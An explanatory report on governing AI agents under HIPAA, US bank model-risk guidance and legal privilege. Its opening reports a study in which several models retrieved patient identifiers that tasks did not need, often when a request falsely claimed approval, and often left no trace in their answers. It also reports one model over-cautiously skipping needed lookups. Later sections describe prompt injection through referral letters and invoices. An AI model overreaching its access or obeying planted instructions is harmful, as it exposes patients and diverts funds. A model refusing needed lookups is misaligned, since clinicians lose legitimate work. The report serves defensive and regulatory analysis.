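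DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus fetched identifiers for tasks that didn't need them. They did so in 14% to 97% of trials under the weakest policy, depending on the model, and in 1% to 7% under the strictest. GPT-5.5 stopped once the policy was strict enough, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did it. The comparison between models is rough because Lee and colleagues tested the last two with only one phrasing of each request.

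The most effective way to get unneeded identifiers was to claim, without evidence, that someone had approved the access. Under the three stricter policies, this worked on the first three models in 43% to 76% of trials, while a plain request worked in at most 1.3%. The tests did not include instructions hidden in a document, so attackers probably have more ways to get these identifiers than the tests covered.

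Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the unnecessary lookups left no canary in the answer. A hospital that checks only what its agent writes would miss these lookups, so it has to check the record of tool calls. The extra access seems to add little, since answers were about equally complete with and without it.

Lee and colleagues then tried adding a step before each lookup that DeepSeek's model proposed, to check whether the task required identifiers. Claude Opus 4.8, used as the checker, blocked every unnecessary lookup and wrongly refused 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but only because the researchers had already labelled every task. A hospital could use that rule for routine work such as discharge summaries, but would have more trouble applying it to questions that doctors type in freely.

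A model's own caution can also cause errors. Under the second-strictest policy, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups it needed, which in a hospital might mean a referral without the patient's name.

HIPAA doesn't require a check on every lookup. Lee and colleagues describe their check as a stricter rule that a hospital might choose to impose. A hospital could therefore give an agent a clinician's role, let it read far more than it needs, and still have a decent argument that it complied with HIPAA.

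### Finding every copy

HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic records, probably has more influence on how engineers build the system. It requires the hospital to analyze where patient information is and what could happen to it there. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that an agent increases the number of those places. Information enters through the prompt, passes through tool calls, stays in the agent's memory and is recorded in step-by-step logs. Amazon sells services for handling this, but its description matches how agents work.

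Dhiman adds that patient data also needs protection in places that are easy to forget. Many agents search records through an index of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the text from these numbers, even though they look meaningless to a person, so the index needs the same protection as the notes. The old cases that engineers keep for testing new versions of the agent need it too.

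The Security Rule also requires audit controls, which record activity in systems that hold patient information. Dhiman thinks a hospital should be able to reconstruct who saw which information through the AI, including the prompts and the passages the agent retrieved, but also advises switching off or redacting prompt logs that contain patient information. A hospital can do both if the log identifies the patient by an internal number and lists the task, the time and the parts of the record the agent opened, without copying their contents. An investigator with the right access could then look up the contents in the record.

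### Removing the identifiers

HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to de-identify data so that the Privacy Rule no longer applies to it. One of them, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, ages over 89, and every part of a date except the year. The last kind is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

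Under the other method, expert determination, a qualified statistician examines the data and certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. This method can keep details that Safe Harbor removes, such as exact dates, if the expert finds other ways to lower the risk. It suits a fixed research dataset better than an agent that handles new notes every hour, because the expert can't inspect every redacted note and has to judge the redaction process instead.

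Both methods apply to free text as well as database fields, but software has trouble with free text. In *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare*, Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi (2025) tested detection on 500 discharge notes containing 2,350 identifiers. Search patterns, which look for features such as the format of a record number, found 67.3% of the identifiers. A small language model trained on clinical text found 89.8%, and the two together found 97.6%. The combined method therefore missed about 56 identifiers, or one for every nine notes. The paper also reports only three pieces of "residual PHI" for the combined method, but it doesn't define that number, which is hard to reconcile with the 97.6%.

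Real notes may be harder to de-identify than the ones in this test. The dataset's publishers had already removed the real identifiers, and a language model filled the gaps with synthetic names and dates, which were probably tidier than those a tired doctor writes.

Removing every obvious identifier can still leave a patient recognizable. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the Massachusetts governor's hospital record in a dataset without names by matching his birth date, sex and ZIP code to a voter list. Safe Harbor now blocks that match, but a note might still reveal who a patient is by describing an unusual accident that made the local news. EPIC, a privacy group, urges organizations to reassess their de-identification methods because even data that meets HIPAA's standard can be re-identified.

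Language models will probably make such matching easier. A model can read thousands of notes for unusual details and, if it has a search tool, look for news stories that fit. It is uncertain how often this would succeed on properly redacted hospital notes. An expert who certified a "very small" risk some years ago presumably assumed that a person would do the matching by hand.

### One discharge summary, two designs

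Suppose the captain of an island's only ferry, aged 58, has knee surgery on March 2, 2026, and returns to the hospital on March 16 with a blood clot in the lung. The doctors prescribe apixaban, a blood thinner, at 10 mg twice a day for a week and 5 mg twice a day after that. The patient goes home on March 19, so no nurse will be there to change the dose on March 23. An agent reads the record and drafts the discharge summary, which a doctor then reviews.

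In the first design, the agent sends the full record to a cloud model under a business associate agreement. The model has everything it needs, including the dates, so it has the best chance of writing a good summary. But the captain's name and diagnosis stay on the provider's servers for as long as the provider keeps prompts, and a thief who broke into those servers would get both. The agreement gives the provider a reason to be careful, because it requires the provider to protect the data and report a breach, but the agreement can't get stolen data back.

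The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Instructions hidden in a referral letter might lead it to open another patient's record or put the captain's details into a message to the wrong person. The agreement can't prevent this, but the hospital can limit the agent's tools to one patient at a time and let it save drafts only in that patient's record.

In the second design, software at the hospital redacts the record before any of it reaches the model. The table shows what plain Safe Harbor redaction does to the captain's record.

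| In the record | After redaction | Effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery on March 2, clot on March 16 | Both dates become "2026" | The model can't tell that the clot came two weeks after the surgery |
| Lower dose from March 23 | "Lower dose from 2026" | The patient doesn't learn when to change the dose |
| Age 58 | Stays | None |
| Apixaban, 10 mg twice a day | Stays | None |
| Captain of the island's only ferry | Probably stays, because no search pattern fits it | None, but anyone on the island would know who it is |

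The hospital can repair most of the damage. Its software could replace the name with a placeholder and the dates with day counts, so that the surgery is on day 0, the clot on day 14 and the change of dose on day 21. After the model writes the summary, the software puts the real name and dates back. The list that links placeholders to patients stays at the hospital.

A redactor can also remove too much. Neupane and colleagues give the example of "John Smith, 55, diagnosed with NSCLC in 2022" (NSCLC is a type of lung cancer). Their software replaces the name, age, disease and year, although Safe Harbor would have required it to remove only the name. Removing the disease might make sense for a billing clerk, but nobody could write a discharge summary from what is left.

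The second design exposes much less if a thief breaks into the provider, but the hospital still needs the contract. If the hospital discharges 100 patients a day and its notes resemble those in the test, the redactor will miss about 11 identifiers daily. Any of these could turn a supposedly de-identified note back into protected information, and sending that note to a company without an agreement would be a violation. A careful hospital therefore signs the agreement anyway. In payments, keeping the card number away from the agent reduces both the risk and the paperwork, whereas automatic redaction reduces a hospital's risk but probably leaves most of the paperwork. Hospitals therefore have less reason to do it.

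Redaction also protects less against prompt injection than it appears to. The model can't reveal a name it never received, but the hospital's software puts names back into whatever the model writes. If a hidden instruction has changed where the summary goes, the captain's name will go there too.

### An architecture with HIPAA in its title

Some researchers have tried to build the legal duties into the agent's software. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems*, combine access rules, redaction before and after the model runs, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Neupane and colleagues (2025) describe an early version in more detail.

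When a cardiologist asks that version for a summary, the software first checks the request against a policy, which might allow cardiologists to read heart records between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. If the model belongs to an outside company, the software also checks that a business associate agreement is in force and refuses the request if it isn't. This is useful because an expired contract then stops the agent without anyone having to remember to check. The software then redacts the record, passes it to the model and redacts the answer. It logs each decision and stores both the raw and the redacted answers, so the hospital has to protect the log too.

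The early version also limits how much anyone can learn in one session. It rates each item of information from 1 to 5 for sensitivity, adds up the ratings and multiplies the total by the number of items accessed. The limit is 20 for a cardiologist and 10 for a billing clerk. Three items of sensitivity 2 give a cardiologist a score of 18, but a fourth raises it to 32 and ends the session. A discharge summary needs far more than four facts. In the tests, the software ended every session that went over the limit, which shows that the limit is enforced but not that it is set at a sensible level.

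For the 2026 paper, Tripathi and colleagues ran their system 107,800 times on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research dataset from a Boston hospital. They varied the user's permissions and removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They measured how much patient information the system exposed relative to its policy, how much leaked through the redaction, and how useful the output remained. The combined layers substantially reduced exposure, kept the output useful for authorized users, and held up against the researchers' prompt injection attacks.

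Those results are encouraging for a laboratory test. But the tests measure exposure against a policy without checking the policy itself, so a hospital whose policy lets billing clerks see too much would still score well. None of the three measures covers whether someone could identify a patient from the details that remain, as with the ferry captain. MIMIC-IV also contains no real identifiers, so the tests can't show how well the redactor handles them.

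No software test can establish that a hospital complies with HIPAA, because the hospital still has to analyze its own risks, sign its contracts and train its staff. HHS also doesn't certify products as compliant.

### What changed in 2026

HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026. They take effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Final Rule* (Pennic, 2026), an article in HIT Consultant, describes the main provisions. A hospital will have 15 days to answer a patient's request for records, half the previous limit, with one possible extension of 30 days. Patients can have their electronic records sent free of charge to a personal health app. Hospitals and insurers must comply by July 2027, with more time to revise some business associate agreements.

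The Security Rule hasn't changed. HHS proposed a stricter version in January 2025 but has put off the final rule until at least July 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suspects HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) criticizes the draft for requiring encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The association represents health record software vendors that would have to comply, but the criticism is fair because a hospital can't easily prove that it meets an unnamed standard.

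The Security Rule was written long before language models, so for now a hospital that deploys an agent has to decide for itself what a reasonable risk analysis of that agent contains.

### When the patient brings the agent

The new right to send records to an app will put more records outside HIPAA. Whether HIPAA applies depends on which organization holds the data, and the new rule defines personal health apps as ones that hospitals, insurers and their business associates don't manage. Suppose the ferry captain has the hospital send the record to an app whose agent answers health questions. The hospital must protect the record until it arrives. After that, HIPAA doesn't bind the app company, even if the company uses the same model as the hospital. If the hospital had hired the company to provide the app to its patients, the company would be a business associate and HIPAA would apply.

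Other laws cover part of the gap. A Federal Trade Commission rule requires vendors of personal health records to tell people about breaches (Wicklund, 2024, *FTC Finalizes Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule*). Morgan Lewis also points to state laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. Still, the captain's app doesn't have to meet a minimum necessary standard, and HIPAA doesn't require it to analyze its risks. Its agent may also read the captain's email, and anyone can plant an instruction there by sending a message.

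Patients still have good reasons to want an agent to read their records. Someone with a rare disease may get more from an agent that has read their full history than from a ten-minute appointment. According to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026), the patient-access advocates Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari welcomed the changes and want records in a form AI can use.

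HIPAA also does little to regulate whether an agent's medical advice is correct, at the hospital or in the app. Suppose the hospital's agent leaves the change of dose out of the captain's summary, and the doctor who signs it doesn't notice. The captain keeps taking double the intended dose and may bleed. If the summary went only to the right people over a secure connection, the hospital has probably complied with HIPAA. The Security Rule does require hospitals to protect records from improper alteration, which would be relevant if the agent had overwritten the correct dose in the record. The Food and Drug Administration regulates some software that supports clinical decisions, but under a separate body of law. Once the hospital saves the summary in the record, the captain has a right under HIPAA to request a correction, but first has to find out that the dose is wrong.

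## Bank model-risk rules: from validated models to tiers of agent autonomy

HIPAA does little to check whether an agent's answers are right. US bank regulators worried about wrong answers from models long before AI agents existed, because a bank that lends on a faulty formula can lose a lot of money. In 2011 they advised banks to test the models they rely on, document how they work and have independent staff look for faults. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance and left AI agents out of the new version. That November, one of the regulators gave its examiners a framework that ranks agents by the harm they could do and by how much they decide without a person.

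### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. A typical example is a scorecard, a formula that uses facts such as income and existing debt to estimate how likely a borrower is to default.

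A model can cause losses because the formula is wrong, or because the bank uses a sound formula for the wrong job, such as applying a scorecard built on car loans to mortgages. To catch either problem, a bank has to know which models it has. The regulators wanted banks to keep an inventory listing each model's purpose, any limits on its use, its inputs, its last update and the people responsible for it.

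Before a bank used a model, reviewers had to check its conceptual soundness, or whether its design made sense. For the scorecard, they would ask why the developers chose its variables and whether the borrowers in the data resembled the bank's future customers. They would also change the inputs slightly. If an extra $1,000 of income raised the estimated chance of default from 3% to 20%, they would suspect a fault.

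Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Say the bank makes 10,000 loans and the scorecard gives each a 3% chance of default, so the bank expects about 300 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and the total would fall between 267 and 333 about 95% of the time. If 380 borrowers default, the bank should find out why. The formula may be bad, or many borrowers may have lost their jobs at once in a recession, in which case defaults were not independent.

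The Federal Reserve and OCC considered "effective challenge" the guiding principle. It means critical analysis by informed people who have no stake in the model's approval and enough influence to get the model changed. The regulators wanted these reviewers to have explicit authority to challenge developers. If the reviewers found serious faults, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use or allow it only under tight limits.

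After approval, a bank was to review each model at least once a year and track how often staff overrode it, since frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work. The bank also had to validate any material change before using the changed model.

These requirements made some models much easier to defend than others. A scorecard with 12 variables and one purpose, re-estimated once a year, needs one large review and then a yearly check. A bank that changes the scorecard every month or extends it to new products has to repeat part of that work each time. Banks also had to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, which is easier with 12 variables than with 1,200. They could spend less effort on models that mattered less, but for important decisions the guidance gave them reason to prefer a narrow, stable and well-documented system.

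### Why agents are hard to validate

An agent that pays a bank's suppliers has almost none of these qualities. It reads an invoice, compares it with the purchase order, looks up the supplier's account and submits the payment. It may not even be a model under the 2011 definition, because a payment is an action, not an estimate. Regulators would still have expected the bank to control it, because they also wanted a "rigorous control process" for more qualitative methods outside the definition.

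Reviewers can't examine a language model's design as they would a scorecard's. The language model has billions of parameters, none of which represents a factor such as income, and the vendor usually keeps the training data secret. The 2011 guidance told banks that couldn't see inside a vendor's product to rely more on testing how its outputs changed with the inputs and on comparing its results with those of other models.

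Testing a model by varying its inputs works well when the inputs are 12 numbers. An agent that pays invoices can be given any text, and one added sentence in an invoice may lead it to pay a different account. Prompt injection therefore fits a warning sign in the 2011 guidance, under which an unexpectedly large change in output after a small change in input can indicate an unstable model. A reviewer can test a few thousand sentences and still miss one that an attacker could use.

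The agent may also treat the same invoice differently on two runs, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. One successful test therefore doesn't show that the agent will handle that invoice correctly every time. If the agent handles 1,000 test invoices without a wrong payment, the true error rate could still be about 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests). At 5,000 invoices a day, that would mean about 15 wrong payments. The bank would need about 15,000 tests without an error to be similarly confident of fewer than one wrong payment a day. These estimates hold only if the test invoices resemble the real ones.

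Those results apply to one version of the agent. When the vendor replaces the model, the bank has to test again, and it often can't postpone the change forever because vendors retire old versions. A new instruction, tool or policy document can change the agent's behavior too.

A bank can test an agent faster than a scorecard. It has to wait months or years to learn which borrowers a scorecard should have flagged, but it can run an agent overnight on 15,000 test invoices whose correct answers it already knows. Repeating the tests is therefore fairly easy once someone has written them. Keeping them realistic is harder, particularly when fraudsters change their methods.

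Tools also create a problem because the 2011 guidance was written for models that report a number to a person who then decides, whereas an agent carries out its own decision. The same language model may be nearly harmless when it can only draft emails and dangerous when it can send money, so an examiner would learn very little from a single bank-wide approval of the model. The bank has to test each combination of model, instructions and tools.

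Banks in Britain have made a similar complaint. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), participants in the Bank of England's roundtables in February said that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread. Firms there wanted to shift toward testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The difficulties are real, but the firms' view isn't neutral, since they would save money if regulators dropped traditional validation.

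### The April 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations more on risk.

A model is now a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rules not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) and agents, on the grounds that they are novel and changing rapidly. Other AI models, such as those that only estimate the chance of fraud, remain in scope.

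The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do unusual business. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. But the Federal Reserve adds in a footnote that regulators may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

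Much of the older advice remains in softer form. The regulators still describe validation, monitoring and effective challenge as sound practice, and they say model inventories are common in the industry. They no longer call for a yearly review, so a bank can decide how often to validate a model based on the model and its use. If the need is urgent, a bank may also use a model before validation is complete, with extra limits or closer monitoring in the meantime.

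Agents still fall under a bank's ordinary risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reasonably concludes that they are subject to the same general expectations as the rest of the bank, but those expectations don't specify how many test invoices are enough or who should write them.

The new boundaries could affect how a bank divides a job. In a lending system, an agent might collect pay slips and draft letters while a conventional scorecard estimates the chance of default. The scorecard is in scope, so the bank can validate its estimate in the usual way. The bank must also check what the agent enters into the scorecard, because a monthly salary entered as a yearly one would produce a bad estimate even if the formula is sound.

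The exclusion of deterministic rules also helps, but less. A bank can add a line of ordinary code that blocks any payment over $10,000 without building a validation file for it under SR 26-2. The bank should still test that the block works, but adding it takes little work. Oddly, the scope of SR 26-2 also means that banks get detailed advice on a statistical fraud model but almost none on an agent that can freeze a customer's account. Since the advice isn't binding, this probably gives banks only a weak reason to prefer the agent.

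The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the regulators would "in the near future" ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned on July 9, and there is no clear sign that the regulators have published it since. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) predicted in May that the OCC would offer some guidance on AI. The OCC issued such guidance in November, but addressed it to examiners.

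### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, November 4, 2026) presents a framework for examining how banks use AI. It follows an executive order from the fall in using "super intelligence" for the systems that regulators previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the result.

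According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no expectations for banks, not even that they assess themselves against it. Examiners may use it alongside their existing methods, and should adapt their questions to the size of the bank and the importance of the agent's work. They shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, the examiner can treat the mistake as an operational failure, as if a clerk had made it.

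The OCC divides the subject into 16 components, grouped under six pillars. The table applies the pillars to the invoice agent. The examples in the last column do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Pay approved invoices from listed suppliers |
| Risk | What happens if it gets something wrong | Money goes to a thief and may be impossible to recover |
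| Control | What prevents harmful actions | The payment system refuses accounts that aren't on the list |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and answers for it | A named payments manager reviews its activity daily |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can stop the agent and pay invoices by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that controls still work | A tester tries a forbidden payment each month and records the result |

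The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, the remaining human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (how far the bank has handed decisions and actions to the software). These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

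The OCC uses "agent" broadly here, since a rules-based program may contain no language model, but its point applies equally to agents that contain one. It also corrects a weakness of the April definition, under which a simple program that moved large sums could escape attention because it wasn't statistical.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists more factors that a bank may consider, including whether anyone can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and what the agent has permission to do. The bank may assess an agent before deployment and again after a material change. It may also borrow some principles from model risk management but adapt validation to systems that vary between runs or that a vendor keeps updating.

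The framework includes two forms of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches, and that person must have the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

### A drafting assistant and a payment agent

Suppose the bank has a powerful drafting assistant for internal memos and an invoice agent that runs on a much weaker model. Applying the OCC's factors gives roughly this result.

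| Factor | Drafting assistant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | A misleading memo | A payment to the wrong account |
| Can someone reverse it? | Usually, by correcting the memo | Perhaps not, if the payment is instant |
| Transfer of agency | Low, because staff decide what to do with the draft | High, because the agent initiates payments |
| Permissions | Reads selected files and saves drafts | Reads invoices and uses a payment tool |
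| Likely tier | Low | High |

The assistant stays in the low tier only while its use stays the same. If lending staff start using it to write letters to rejected applicants, a false reason for a rejection could put the bank in breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bank may notice this because the purpose has changed, but it is less likely to notice if staff gradually stop reading the memos before acting on them. The software and its written purpose would be unchanged, but the assistant would in effect be making decisions.

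The bank has to decide which of the invoice agent's payments a person must approve. If the agent handles 400 invoices a day and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 20 hours of staff time a day, which leaves little reason to have the agent. The bank could instead hold for review only payments over $10,000 and payments to new or changed accounts. If 30 invoices a day meet either condition, review takes an hour and a half. These holds would also have stopped a fraud like the $88,000 one described earlier, if the reviewer recognized it.

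An attacker who knows the threshold could split a $30,000 payment into four $7,500 invoices, so the payment system also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier. Suppose it also caps all payments without approval at $50,000 a day, and the manager checks the agent's activity every afternoon. An attacker who controls the agent could steal at most about $50,000 before the manager could notice. If nobody checks for three days over a long weekend, the possible loss rises to $150,000.

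Monitoring also has to happen early enough for someone to prevent the harm. A manager who sees a fraudulent instant payment two minutes after it leaves has the authority to intervene but no practical way to get the money back. The bank could hold the agent's payments until 4 p.m. and let the manager cancel any of them before then. Suppliers would wait a few hours longer, which seems a minor drawback, but a trading agent that must act within seconds couldn't use this delay.

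Tiers that focus on transactions may understate other dangers. Bunq's assistant, for example, could deliver a phishing message without moving any money. A bank that put every agent without a payment tool in its lowest tier would miss this danger. An examiner could object to that classification based on the OCC's wider list of factors, which includes the effect on customers.

### Agents at BNY and Wells Fargo

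In June 2025 BNY told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had dozens of AI agents, which it called "digital employees." One kind looked for weaknesses in code and another validated payment instructions. Each agent had its own login and a human manager, and worked within a single team so that it couldn't see information from across the bank. The coding agent sent any fix it wrote to its manager for approval.

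Separate logins and narrow access protect BNY just as they would protect the shop with the refund agent. Having a manager approve code changes makes sense because a bad change to a bank's software can affect millions of accounts. The risk from the payment agents depends largely on whether their approval releases the money or only sends the instruction on to a person.

Wells Fargo gave the language model in its customer assistant, Fargo, a much smaller role. Customers can ask Fargo to pay a bill or transfer money. Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, told VentureBeat in April 2025 that the bank's own systems removed personal details before sending a request to Google's model. The model identified what the customer wanted, and the bank's software carried out the request.

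In that design, Fargo is barely an AI agent in the sense used here, because the model doesn't choose its own series of steps. It can select the wrong service for a request, but it can't create a new way to move money. The bank can also test it more like a conventional model, by collecting 10,000 customer requests and counting how many it assigns to the right service. However, Fargo can help only with tasks for which the bank has already built a service.

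These are the banks' own accounts from 2025, so they show which controls the banks wanted to advertise, not how well those controls worked. Both banks may have changed their systems since. Still, both designs came before the OCC's framework and already limited permissions in ways it now encourages. The banks had their own money and customers to protect, so they might have chosen similar controls even without a regulator.

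### What examiners were asking in 2026

Examiners were asking about agents before the November framework. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used agents for cyber defense and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, who do not say which answers the regulators considered satisfactory.

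Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, adds that regulators had asked what limits banks place on these systems and how they monitor them. A bank can answer these questions with facts about the agent. For example, an examiner can ask to see that the payment system refuses more than $50,000 a day without approval, whereas a general claim that the agent is safe is easier to dispute.

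Anand and colleagues report a different emphasis in Europe, where the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. That could lead a bank to keep enough trained staff to process payments by hand, a need that testing the agent's accuracy would not reveal.

State supervisors published their own guide in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and most of these are small. The guide could therefore reach many banks below SR 26-2's $30 billion threshold and outside the OCC's authority. A small bank that buys its agent from a vendor may also learn from the guide what to request before signing.

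Banks can also use a voluntary framework that a group of bank executives and regulators developed and the Treasury Department released. It adapts a general AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), it includes a questionnaire about how far a bank has adopted AI, a matrix of risks and controls, a guidebook and a reference guide to the controls' objectives. The matrix saves a bank from writing its own list of risks and controls, but it can also encourage staff to fill in every row without testing any of the controls.

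### Whether guidance without standards still works

Some people in banking think examiners can influence agents well enough without a rule. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Stanley (2026) adds in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks are obliged to deal with the risks even without definitive guidance.

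Banks have practical reasons to agree. An examiner who asks about an agent this year can ask again next year, and the regulator can order changes if it finds an unsafe practice. A bank usually can't tell in advance exactly what the examiner will consider unsafe. Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding. The November framework may therefore affect how banks design agents almost as soon as their compliance departments read it, even though the OCC has said it isn't meant for banks.

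The case against this view is that examiners now have plenty of questions but no standard for judging the answers. Regulators have said they won't criticize a bank solely for departing from the April guidance, which excludes agents anyway. The OCC wrote in November that riskier uses "may warrant" more independent validation, so a bank can argue that its own agent doesn't need it. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* explains that regulators will criticize a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. Examiners may struggle to establish that link for a new kind of agent before money has gone missing.

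Losing the clear expectation of independent challenge is probably the most serious part of this. Under the 2011 guidance, reviewers with no stake in a model were supposed to be able to stop its use. The team that builds the invoice agent wants to launch it, and the vendor wants to sell it, so neither has much reason to search for the invoice that fools it. The identity-checking agents described earlier had attack tests, but internal audit, not the tests, found the superseded policy. A bank can still give independent staff this job, and the OCC's framework includes a component on independent challenge, but no federal guidance clearly calls for it for agents.

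This will matter more to some banks than to others. Large banks have spent 15 years building validation departments under SR 11-7 and are unlikely to dissolve them because of a footnote. Their reviewers can apply much of what they know to agents, even if they give up on explaining the model's parameters. A smaller bank with no such department may depend on the vendor's tests. It would have needed less validation under the old guidance too, but it now has even less reason to pay for an independent test.

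Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because US regulators keep examination findings confidential. Nobody can count how many agents banks redesigned after an examiner's question, or how many weak ones passed without comment. Public enforcement orders would reveal some failures, but usually long after the bank chose its design, and they would contain little about examinations that went well.

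The old guidance also had weaknesses. A bank that tried to satisfy every part of SR 11-7 could have documented the theory behind a language model at length without ever testing how the agent handled a fraudulent invoice. It might also have kept an older, weaker model to avoid another validation. Excluding agents makes sense if it spares banks this work, but banks can keep an inventory and use an independent reviewer even if no one fully understands the model.

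*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, suggests asking whether a bank can name, without making a phone call, the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The question would quickly expose a missing inventory, though a bank could pass by putting the same executive's name beside 200 agents. An examiner could learn more by choosing one agent and asking someone outside its development team to attempt a forbidden payment in a test copy of the system. The bank would have to show where the payment stopped, who received the alert and how long it took them to switch the agent off.

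## Legal privilege: confidential tools used under a lawyer's direction

A bank keeps records of its agents partly so that examiners can read them. A law firm needs records too, but it must keep many of them from its client's opponents. If a judge decides that a client's conversations with an AI tool aren't protected, the other side may get to read the client's doubts and admissions. US courts ruled on several such conversations in 2026, and the rulings give lawyers a reason to prefer tools that they choose and supervise, from providers that have promised confidentiality.

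### Privilege, work product and the duty of confidentiality

Say a company sells biscuits that contain peanuts, with no warning on the packet, and takes nine days to recall them after its operations manager finds out. If the manager emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the delay could lose a lawsuit, attorney-client privilege probably protects the email. As Rakoff (2026) explains in *United States v. Heppner*, the privilege generally covers communications between a client and a lawyer that they meant to keep confidential, did keep confidential, and made to obtain or provide legal advice. It doesn't cover the facts in the email, so the opponent's lawyer can still ask the manager under oath how long the recall took.

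Work-product protection covers material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on which witnesses seem weak. In federal civil cases it comes mainly from Rule 26(b)(3), which applies to documents prepared by or for a party or its representative. A judge may release the factual parts to an opponent who badly needs them and can't reasonably get them elsewhere, but a lawyer's opinions have stronger protection. Showing a privileged email to an outsider usually forfeits the privilege, but work product usually stays protected unless the outsider is an adversary or is likely to pass it to one.

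Lawyers also have a professional duty of confidentiality. It covers nearly everything a lawyer learns from representing a client, including facts that privilege doesn't protect, and it applies even if nobody sues. A lawyer who breaks it can face discipline. The duty doesn't by itself keep a document out of court, so a lawyer choosing an AI tool has to consider both the disciplinary rules and what a judge might later decide about privilege.

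### Heppner's 31 documents

In November 2025 the FBI arrested Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and searched his home. The agents seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Heppner already knew he was a target of the investigation when he used Claude to write reports on his defense strategy and possible arguments. His lawyers claimed privilege, arguing that he had typed in information they had given him, had prepared the reports in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

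Federal judge Rakoff ruled for the government in February 2026. Claude is not a lawyer, so the first element of privilege was missing, and that alone defeated the claim.

Rakoff also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, relying on Anthropic's privacy policy from February 2025. Under that policy, the company collected users' prompts and Claude's answers and used both for training. It could also disclose personal data to third parties in connection with a dispute, even without a subpoena. Heppner therefore had no reasonable expectation that his exchanges would stay private.

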